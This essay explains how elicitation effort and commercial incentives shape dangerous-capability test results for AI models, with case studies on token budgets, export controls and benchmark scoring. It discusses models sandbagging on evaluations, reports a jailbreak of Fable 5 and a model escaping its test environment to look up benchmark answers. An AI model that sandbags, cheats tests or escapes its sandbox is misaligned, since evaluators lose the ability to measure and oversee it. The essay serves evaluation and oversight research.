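# How commercial incentives can bias the testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities

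## What capability elicitation is and how effort changes the result

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a beginner through producing a pathogen. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and governments and independent groups run some of them too. Most large developers have published policies that tie particular results to extra security, restricted access or a halt in development, and several laws now build on those policies.

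The result of a capability test depends on how hard the testers try. A model that fails a hacking exercise when given a one-line request may complete it when given a command line, a large amount of computation and twenty attempts. Elicitation means getting a trained model to perform as well as it can, and elicitation effort is the staff time, computation, attempts, tools and further training that go into it. The company that built the model usually decides how much effort to make and has a financial interest in the result, so commercial incentives can influence what looks like a technical measurement.

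Testers cannot test the harm itself, so they use stand-ins. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, divides the procedure into four steps: specify the harm to measure, build a "proxy task" that resembles it, elicit the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolate from that performance to the harm. In cybersecurity, the usual proxy is a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model must break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Larger tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that may take dozens of steps to take over. A badly chosen proxy will give misleading results even if testers elicit the model's best performance on it.

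### What a threshold triggers

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covered the frameworks of twelve companies and found capability thresholds in nine. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or some other action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. The company may not deploy a model at the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical threshold, the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

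On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its model Astra. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The doubt was enough for OpenAI to tighten its security controls, pause internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them, and monitor every use of the model as an agent. By September 1, further tests had settled the question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company had by then delayed parts of the model's development and release, and that it planned to open the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first.

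Other frameworks are less binding. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following on its own. GovAI also writes that company frameworks served as a foundation for legislation in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and the EU (the AI Act).

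### The means of elicitation

Prompting is the cheapest elicitation method. Showing a model a few solved examples before the question, or telling it to reason step by step, raises its score on many benchmarks without changing the model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that a few solved examples improved a model's score on one language benchmark as much as training it with 26 times the computation. The examples helped less on other benchmarks.

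Tools can make up for a model's smaller size. Toolformer, a 2023 model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), learned to use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. In a hacking test, the equivalent tools are a command line and a programming environment.

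A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a new scaffold improved GPT-4 Turbo's results on a benchmark of software flaws. The model at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When Project Naptime researchers put it in a new scaffold, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The example is old for this field, and Barnett and Thiergart suggest that models trained to act as agents may come to rely less on their scaffolds.

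Testers can also give a model more attempts at each task. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a task in 10% of independent attempts, its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so its chance of succeeding at least once is about 65%. For a success rate p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. One company could therefore accurately report 10% for this model while another accurately reported 65%.

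The formula applies to a single task, and a benchmark average can behave differently. If a model scores 10% because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, ten attempts leave it at 10%. Real models fall between this case and the formula's prediction. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a project to train hacking agents, reports that its 14-billion-parameter model solved 7.7% of one set of capture-the-flag exercises in one attempt and 9.6% in two. If the model had the same 7.7% chance of solving each exercise, two attempts would have yielded 14.8%.

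Repetition also helps more when the user can recognise which attempt worked. A hacker can tell at once whether an exploit has worked, but a beginner with ten different protocols for growing a virus does not know which one is sound. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the difference for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Resubmission added 25.2 percentage points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it did not.

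The result also depends on how much computation the model can use in a single attempt. Models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average a little less than a word, and most tests stop when the model has used up a fixed allowance of them. One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with an allowance below 30 million tokens.

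Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal gets the same score as an inability. Testers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version trained without the usual refusals. The OpenAI clause that METR quotes calls for a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals". Testers need to measure what the model can do without refusals because attackers may get around them with a prompt called a jailbreak, or may steal the model and remove them.

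Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, alters the model's abilities more directly than the other methods do. In *Cyber-Zero*, it raised the share of the exercises that the starting model solved in one attempt from 2.0% to 7.7%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of fine-tuning is usually under 1% of the cost of the original training. Outsiders can fine-tune a model only if they have its weights (the file of its parameters) or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Whether fine-tuning belongs in a test therefore depends on what the developer plans to release and how well it protects what it doesn't release.

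### The score as a function of effort

McFadyen and colleagues turn this into a curve. For each attempt, they record how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its final score. The curve S(t) is the average score over all attempts at a budget of t tokens, counting zero for any attempt that had not reached its final score by then. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, S(t) is the share of attempts that had succeeded within t tokens. A published score is one point on such a curve. *CT0* (2026), a technical report on a cybersecurity model, says that a score on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, "measures the budget as much as the model" when the budget is not stated.

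The steepness of the curve varies a great deal. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, budgets well beyond the usual published limits.

| Benchmark | Usual upper limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
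| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains have a spread nearly as large as their averages, and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro show small gains in the table because testers already run them on generous token budgets. AISI found that performance on those software tasks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget hundreds of times larger produced almost no further gain.

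The scoring method somewhat overstates the benefit of effort, because a cumulative score cannot fall as effort increases. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer a model gave without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

Extra computation improves results most reliably in hacking, which is also one of the main risks that the safety frameworks cover. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As an illustration, AISI says that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30%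 at 50 million, enough to carry it over a capability threshold. That is a little over five percentage points per doubling.

A later AISI analysis measures the same effect in working hours. It estimates how long a task can be, in the time a skilled human would need, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. AISI reports that for the best models on narrow hacking tasks, this limit was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did. A tester who keeps the same token limit year after year will therefore understate the capabilities of each new generation by more than the last, even without intending to.

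More effort doesn't always raise scores, even in security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that bigger budgets raised scores on Cybench but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive exercise, where agents often kept searching after they had missed the key piece of information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, found that a much larger token budget barely raised one model's score on Cybench. The only way to find out whether a score has levelled off is to increase the budget and see whether the score still rises.

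### The "five to twenty times" figure

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives a widely quoted estimate that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training computation. It attributes the estimate to "research" without naming a source, but the numbers match those of Davidson and colleagues in 2023, who called their measure the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation C uses a technique such as tool use, and an otherwise similar model would need an estimated amount C′ to do equally well without the technique, the gain is C′/C.

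Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and ran no experiments of their own. They could often calculate only a minimum, and they said they did not have high confidence in any single estimate. Most techniques came out above five and some above twenty, so the phrase "between five and twenty" wrongly suggests that twenty is an upper limit. Each estimate also applies to particular benchmarks and to models from 2023 or earlier. Testers then had to prompt models to reason step by step, which leading models now do as a normal part of how they work. The figure is good historical evidence that cheap techniques could rival very expensive training, but it does not give a conversion rate for a 2026 model.

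### Why success and failure weigh differently

The earlier model, which solves a task once in ten tries, will fail a single attempt 90% of the time, although it can do the task. Ten attempts would all fail 35% of the time. Fifty would all fail only about 0.5% of the time, so a tester who saw fifty failures could fairly conclude that the success rate is below 10%, but only with that prompt, scaffold and token budget.

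Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, because no principled method exists for telling whether testers have elicited all of its capabilities. This is hard to dispute logically, but it may be too pessimistic as a guide to practice. They concede this for misuse by people, where testers don't need to find every capability as long as they are better at eliciting them than the attackers.

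AISI's April 2026 tests of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview included both a failure and a success. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. AISI pointed out that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections. A newer version later solved the range, but it was not quite the same model, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to extra effort. In the April tests, the model succeeded on another range, and AISI concluded that it was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems on its own. That result did not establish whether it could beat a network with alert defenders.

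Test scores can also overstate what a model can do. Training data sometimes contains the test problems, and testers who tune a prompt on the same tasks they later score will get an inflated result. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends separate sets of tasks for tuning and for scoring. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen some of them before, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had only recently become public.

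### How much effort is enough

A sensible test sets its effort by a reference actor, the attacker or user whose resources it is meant to match, because a test with unlimited resources would describe a danger that no real person poses. Under-elicitation means testing so weakly that the result falls below what that actor could get from the model. Over-elicitation means testing with resources or conditions the actor would not have, and presenting the result as what the actor could achieve.

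The frameworks describe such actors in broad terms. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Another concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that wants to make a new one. These actors require different tests. For an inexperienced actor, AISI suggests taking prompts directly from recorded conversations with inexperienced users, because an expert's careful prompts would reflect skills that a novice lacks.

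A realistic hacking test often requires more effort, because computation is cheap and buying it takes no skill. A 50-million-token attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no particular skill required of the operator. Yet for some of its trend measurements, AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold so that it can compare models, and it acknowledges that this "artificially lowers success rates". These limits are reasonable for tracking progress, but they make the results a poor guide to what a criminal could do with $60 of computation.

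Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation, and an outside attacker's budget sets the standard for only one of them. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates an upper limit on what people could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. The testers stand in for the attackers, so they need to be at least as able; a hundred full-time contractors, for example, probably outmatch the likely pool of lone terrorists. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates an upper limit on the dangerous behaviour that deployment conditions might bring out in the model itself, including abilities it hid by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in the test). Testers may fine-tune the model on similar tasks to train away underperformance, but Redwood Research notes that a model might sandbag only on the few tasks that matter most, and those may never appear in the training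 set.

The developer normally decides which actor to match, which tools and how many attempts to allow, and when to stop. In seven of the frameworks METR surveyed, developers promise serious elicitation, and the EU's code of practice calls for state-of-the-art methods, but none of the clauses METR quotes gives a number of attempts, tokens or staff hours. Anthropic says in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Outsiders rarely see the developer's choices afterwards. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, still listed how to measure human effort in prompting and scaffolding as an open research question, and said that outside evaluators already had too little access. Some organisations publish their token, time and cost limits, but in March 2026 AISI called the practice "not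 yet consistent". Without those limits, a reader cannot tell whether the model lacks an ability or the test stopped too early.

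## Why a developer might test too weakly

If outsiders cannot tell a weak model from a weak test, a developer may gain by testing weakly. The argument runs like this:

1. A finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold is expensive for its developer.
2. The developer decides how much elicitation effort to make, and the effort itself costs time and money.
3. Outsiders cannot see how much effort the developer made.
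4. So a developer that stops early saves on testing, lowers its chance of an expensive finding, and is unlikely to pay for it.

The argument also depends on a usually unstated assumption that a developer can treat a model as safe when tests find nothing dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that developers' safety plans work this way. If evaluators cannot get a model to do well on the stand-in tasks, the developer takes the model to be safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development unless the developer can justify its claim to have elicited the model's abilities adequately. Under that rule, a developer that cut its testing short could have to stop development.

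### What a finding of danger costs

The most direct cost is safeguards, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what they involved for Claude Fable 5. This model is the general-release version of Claude Mythos 5, whose hacking skills Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. It also set its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic knew this would frustrate customers but accepted that in order to sell the model's other abilities.

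Finding a dangerous capability can also lead to security work and delay, as OpenAI's doubts about Astra did. Restricting a release reduces sales, although exclusivity has some publicity value. Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to 12 launch partners in April 2026 and then to about 40 more companies (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). The public had to wait until June for a model of the same class.

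Governments may also make demands of developers. Anthropic has promised US agencies early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security. It will also provide a significant amount of computing power and technical staff to work beside the government's testers.

### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026 the US government forced two models off the market, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. After the release, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

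Amazon told Anthropic about it. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with White House officials on a call that was meant to be about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m. the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model without its approval, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26. The government lifted the controls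 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

The order came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Kahn (2026) suggested in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order could lead investors to ask whether the company could stay at the front of the field.

The sequence of events suggests that the government took Anthropic's model away because of a hole in its safeguards, rather than as a punishment for honest testing. Anthropic had announced in April that the model was dangerous. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the June 9 release and that the government had not objected. In the three days after the release, an outsider reported the hole. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, said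 the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the hole or paused access.

Anthropic disputes how serious the bypass was. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, several much weaker than Fable 5, and all eight completed it. If Anthropic is right, the bypass alone cannot explain why the government acted only against Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic's own announcements had helped set that bar. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, said the company had written the legal basis for the action itself and called it a brand.

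Other causes may have mattered as much as the jailbreak. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman calls the cause "hotly debated" and lists two other possibilities. One is Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that American officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that this decision had damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. The other possibility is Anthropic's long quarrel with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, denied any connection with that quarrel.

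The episode is therefore only weak evidence that disclosing test results harms developers. Anthropic's claims about Mythos exposed the company to government action, but the immediate trigger was a reported safeguard failure. A developer that had tested weakly, found nothing and released the same model without safeguards might have fared much worse.

The consequences of a high test result are clearer for later developers. The official who spoke to Axios said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. A developer that expects this treatment has a reason to prefer a result just below the Mythos level, particularly if officials rely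 on the developer's own tests to decide which models reach it.

### A simple payoff model

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how such costs might affect a developer's decision to test.

Suppose that an AI model is dangerous with probability q, and that testing detects the danger with probability d. Detection costs the developer C in safeguards, delay and lost sales, and brings it V in prestige or new business. A danger that testing misses costs the developer L on average, through lawsuits, lost customers or government action. Before the cost of the tests, the developer's expected payoff is:

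q·[d·(V − C) − (1 − d)·L]

If the developer raises d by Δd, this changes by q·Δd·(V − C + L), because each extra danger that it catches brings V, costs C and avoids L. When the additional testing costs k, it pays only if:

q·Δd·(V − C + L) > k

If q = 0.2 and Δd = 0.4, the extra effort has an 8% chance of catching a danger that the developer would otherwise have missed. With C = 50, V = 10 and L = 20, catching it leaves the developer 20 worse off, so the expected loss is 1.6. If the effort also costs k = 1, the expected loss rises to 2.6, and the developer tests weakly.

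Now suppose that a missed danger costs society 500, including the developer's own loss. The 50 that the developer spends on a detected danger is a real cost to society too. Its gain of 10 can be left out, on the assumption that prestige and sales come mostly at rivals' expense. The same effort is then worth 0.08 × (500 − 50) − 1 = 35 to society. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

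| Case | Value to the developer | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | −2.6 | 35 |
| Testing is free (k = 0) | −1.6 | 36 |
| Danger is more likely (q = 0.5) | −5.0 | 89 |
| A missed danger costs the developer more (L = 60) | 0.6 | 35 |
| Detection costs the developer less (C = 15) | 0.2 | 37.8 |

If C is greater than V and L together, the developer would turn down extra tests even if someone else paid for them. The third row shows a more worrying case. A developer that already suspects its model is dangerous has more to lose from another round of tests, so its interest in testing falls as society's interest rises.

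The model leaves out a lot, including false alarms. Its most questionable assumption is that detection automatically costs C. An unscrupulous developer could test thoroughly, learn what its model can do, and keep quiet, which would often be more useful to it than not knowing. Weak testing becomes the better option when a developer cannot easily hide a finding, because employees know about it or a regulator or court may later read the documents. The argument for under-elicitation therefore applies best to a company that would act on evidence of danger if it found any.

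### Stopping when the result is convenient

The incentive can affect testing even if nobody at the developer makes this calculation. Testers may engage in motivated stopping, which means they look for faults in a test until it gives a convenient result and then stop.

Commercial pressure can easily weaken elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. An agent may do badly on a hacking exercise because a tool crashed, the prompt was unclear or the token allowance ran out halfway through. Suppose a model scores well below the threshold on its first run, a week before launch. The team could read through the failures, repair the tools and try again, or it could report the score, which is a real result that no one has asked it to question. If the model had scored above the threshold, the same team would probably have checked whether the answers had leaked into the training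 data or the scoring had gone wrong. All of these checks are good practice, but the testing becomes biased if the team checks high scores and not low ones.

Selectively rerunning a test can make a team much more likely to miss a dangerous capability, even if it conducts every run properly. Suppose a model is above the danger threshold, but a noisy test wrongly scores it below the threshold in 30% of runs. The team accepts the first low result but reruns the test after a high one, up to three runs in total. It reports a high result only if all three runs are high, which happens about 34% of the time (0.7^3) if the runs are independent. The team therefore misses the danger about 66% of the time, instead of 30% with a single run.

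Nobody in this example intends to deceive, and everyone may believe the final number. That makes motivated stopping more plausible than a deliberate plan to test weakly, which several people would have to agree on and keep secret. The bias is also hard for an insider to prove, because nobody gave an order to stop testing that a whistleblower could report.

Anthropic's response to the Amazon report shows how readily a company scrutinizes an unwelcome result. Anthropic reviewed the evidence for two weeks and ran the comparison with other models, which was well worth making. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and also thought the government had overreacted. But Anthropic would have been under much less pressure to spend two weeks looking for flaws in a reassuring report about Fable 5's safeguards.

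### How well the premises hold

The best reason to doubt that weak testing benefits a developer is that a missed danger can hurt the developer badly. With the starting numbers above, extra testing becomes worthwhile once L passes 52.5. Whether L gets that high depends on how often a missed danger harms the company that missed it. If a disaster would cost the developer 200, but only one missed danger in ten leads to a disaster that people trace to its model, L is 20. That share would have to rise to about 26% for extra testing to be worthwhile.

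Liability is also limited by what a company is worth, so the worst disasters would cost society far more than they cost the developer. Weak testing is itself evidence of negligence if a court asks what the company should have known, but it may protect the company if the court asks what it actually knew.

Concern for reputation probably discourages weak testing more when outsiders can find failures quickly. Amazon took at most two days to find and report the hole in Fable 5's safeguards. But a bypass like that is fairly easy to demonstrate, while demonstrating a capability that the developer missed may require the expensive elicitation that the developer skipped.

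People within a developer also have different incentives. Safety staff often took the job because they worry about dangerous models, and finding one is a professional success for them. Some may even welcome the delay that follows. Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, speculated after the June order that safety-minded people at Anthropic might be pleased with it because it could slow AI development. These motives counteract the commercial incentive, and OpenAI's public doubts about Astra are hard to explain if developers always avoid bad news. Safety staff have less influence when they do not control the launch date or the testing budget.

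The claim that outsiders cannot see how hard a developer tested a model applies best to closed models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the developer's tests and try harder to find dangerous capabilities. Even then, they may find a dangerous capability too late, because the developer cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

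The argument also assumes that the threshold is fixed. A developer that writes its own safety framework can raise the threshold, or weaken the required response to crossing it, without changing the test. Anthropic's current policy, for example, gives the company more discretion than its original one did. But policy changes are public, so critics can compare the old text with the new. A developer that wants to avoid criticism might therefore prefer a weak test, and so might one whose thresholds are fixed by law. A developer has less need to bias the test when its thresholds are vague and it can change them freely.

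Weak tests can also have innocent explanations. Skilled testers are scarce and may get access to a new model only shortly before launch. They may reuse last year's token limit to keep scores comparable. A light test can even be the right choice when a model is far below a threshold and the developer has left a wide safety margin.

These explanations are hard to distinguish from a commercial motive by looking at results, because too little effort lowers the score whatever the reason. However, cost is a poor excuse for some omissions. A long attempt at a hacking task cost AISI about $10, so a company that stops similar attempts much earlier saves little money, though it may save time. Haste can also be partly commercial, since competition strongly influences when a company wants to launch.

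### Weak tests, sandbagging and removed abilities

A model can score low on a dangerous-capability test even when the testers tried hard to elicit the capability. The model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), either on its own or because the developer trained it to. The developer may also have removed the capability, in which case the low score is accurate.

Further testing and fine-tuning can help show why a model scored low. If the test was too weak, more attempts, a larger token budget or better tools should raise the score. If the model is sandbagging, its score may stay low despite these changes but rise after a little fine-tuning, because it already has the skill. If the developer has really removed the skill, fine-tuning has to teach it again, which should take many more examples. This difference is one of degree, so a partly removed skill can look much like a well-hidden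 one.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, provided an unusually clear case of removing training data in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4. During development, the company noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily with this further training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

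Moonshot tested the released model against a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. The tasks involved recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Constantin (2026) adds in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% and V4.1-Flash, an open model from Moonshot's rival DeepSeek, solved 85.7%.

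Weak testing cannot explain the gap between the two versions, because both were given the same test under the same conditions. Moonshot also did not present its model as harmless. A company that wanted a low score for appearances would be unlikely to publish a score of 81%, more than double that of its previous model. The removal was real but modest, raising the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19% of tasks.

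The 81% figure may understate the danger, because criminals with the weights could make more than three attempts and could fine-tune the model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. The comparison does not show how much that would cost. If it is cheap, a determined attacker may be able to get a score closer to 90.5%, or higher. A developer can therefore remove dangerous material honestly and still run a test that underestimates what attackers could do.

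Moonshot's motives can only be inferred. It says it did not want an open model to extend the limits of AI hacking, and that access for defenders is valuable. It was also under political pressure. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August it drew scrutiny because Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

Moonshot justified the release of K3.1 Pro by saying that the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Its evidence was a test that it designed and ran itself, and it had an interest in its own model scoring lower. A rule of this kind also lets Moonshot publish a more dangerous open model three months after each time a competitor releases a stronger closed one, without any change to its tests.

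## What published evaluations show about weak elicitation

Finding out whether developers test too weakly requires testing the same model with different amounts of effort. A few such comparisons are public. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, collected several of them in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). After reading reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Stein-Perlman concluded that all three were under-eliciting their models and therefore underestimating what the models can do.

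Stein-Perlman, a critic of these companies, called the examples "cherry-picked" because the companies had published too little for a systematic analysis. The examples can show that leading developers sometimes got scores well below what others could get, but not how often this happens.

### Two scores for one model

The best-known example comes from RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. Developers run it because a model that can do AI research might greatly speed up the development of more powerful models. It has seven open-ended tasks, such as making a training program run faster. A model scores 0 if it matches the solution it was given at the start, and 1 if it matches an expert's strong solution. According to *RE-Bench*, the paper that introduced the test, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and only 24% matched or beat the expert solution.

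In early 2025 Anthropic ran modified versions of four of the tasks on its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on the previous model, often called Claude Sonnet 3.6. The new model scored 0.24 and the old one 0.21. But as Stein-Perlman pointed out, METR had already got 0.51 from the old model on the same subset. METR's score for the old model was higher than Anthropic's by 0.30, ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models.

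Anthropic had published its score with the caveat that "internal infrastructural differences" made its results "not directly comparable" to METR's, and said it hoped to reduce those differences later. Stein-Perlman assumed this meant Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though perhaps for a good reason, and complained that the company had not explained.

The two testers may also have combined their attempts differently. Anthropic reported an average score, while METR compares models by best-of-k, the best result in k attempts. These measures can differ widely. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of scoring 0.75 on each attempt and otherwise scores 0. Its average score is 0.15, but its best score in ten attempts would average about 0.67, because it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of scoring 0.75 at least once.

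Google DeepMind ran five of the seven tasks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, leaving out two that needed internet access, and at first reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score by METR's method, which according to Stein-Perlman meant counting several attempts, and got about 0.72. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives 0.73. The model was the same and Google describes no new testing, so the change in scoring apparently raised the result almost fivefold.

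A change of that size would be more than enough to explain why METR's score for the Claude model was 2.4 times Anthropic's. That doesn't prove scoring was the cause, but it makes the comparison much weaker evidence of low effort. METR's own data can also produce a far lower score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives the same model 0.09 by counting each of METR's logged attempts on all seven tasks as a pass or a fail.

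When a researcher can run each version of a program and keep the fastest, counting the best of several attempts is usually a better way to estimate risk. Anthropic had earlier planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that such a model could probably be improved to succeed much more often. Yet it judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard software tasks by its average success rate, which was 23%, below the 50% threshold.

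Google's correction raised the score fivefold, but Google still concluded that the model was far from matching human performance and that its "poor median performance" ruled out a large acceleration of AI research. The median is a defensible measure if the risk depends on reliable work. But because such a large increase left the conclusion unchanged, the conclusion probably didn't rest on the score.

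### A retest with better tools

The clearest case of low effort is the buffer overflow test on which GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta published the original result in 2024 and concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". Meta had given each model a whole source file and asked for an answer in a fixed format, with no room for written reasoning.

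Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, first repeated the test with Meta's prompt. They then let the models reason, browse the code, run Python and use a debugger, in attempts of up to 16 steps. They varied the tools and the number of attempts separately, so their results show which mattered more. The scores run from 0 to 1, with credit for partial solutions.

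| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Reasoning and tools, 1 attempt | Reasoning and tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored far higher in one attempt with tools than in twenty without them. The weaker models gained much less, partly because they struggled to operate so many tools. Glazunov and Brand had also under-elicited at least one of the weaker models. When they added a sentence telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a vulnerability, its score for 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

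Some of the improvement on a second set of tasks came from a fault in the test. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 with tools, but many of the problems had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. The score fell to 0.55 when Glazunov and Brand removed that solution, so a higher score on a retest is not necessarily more accurate.

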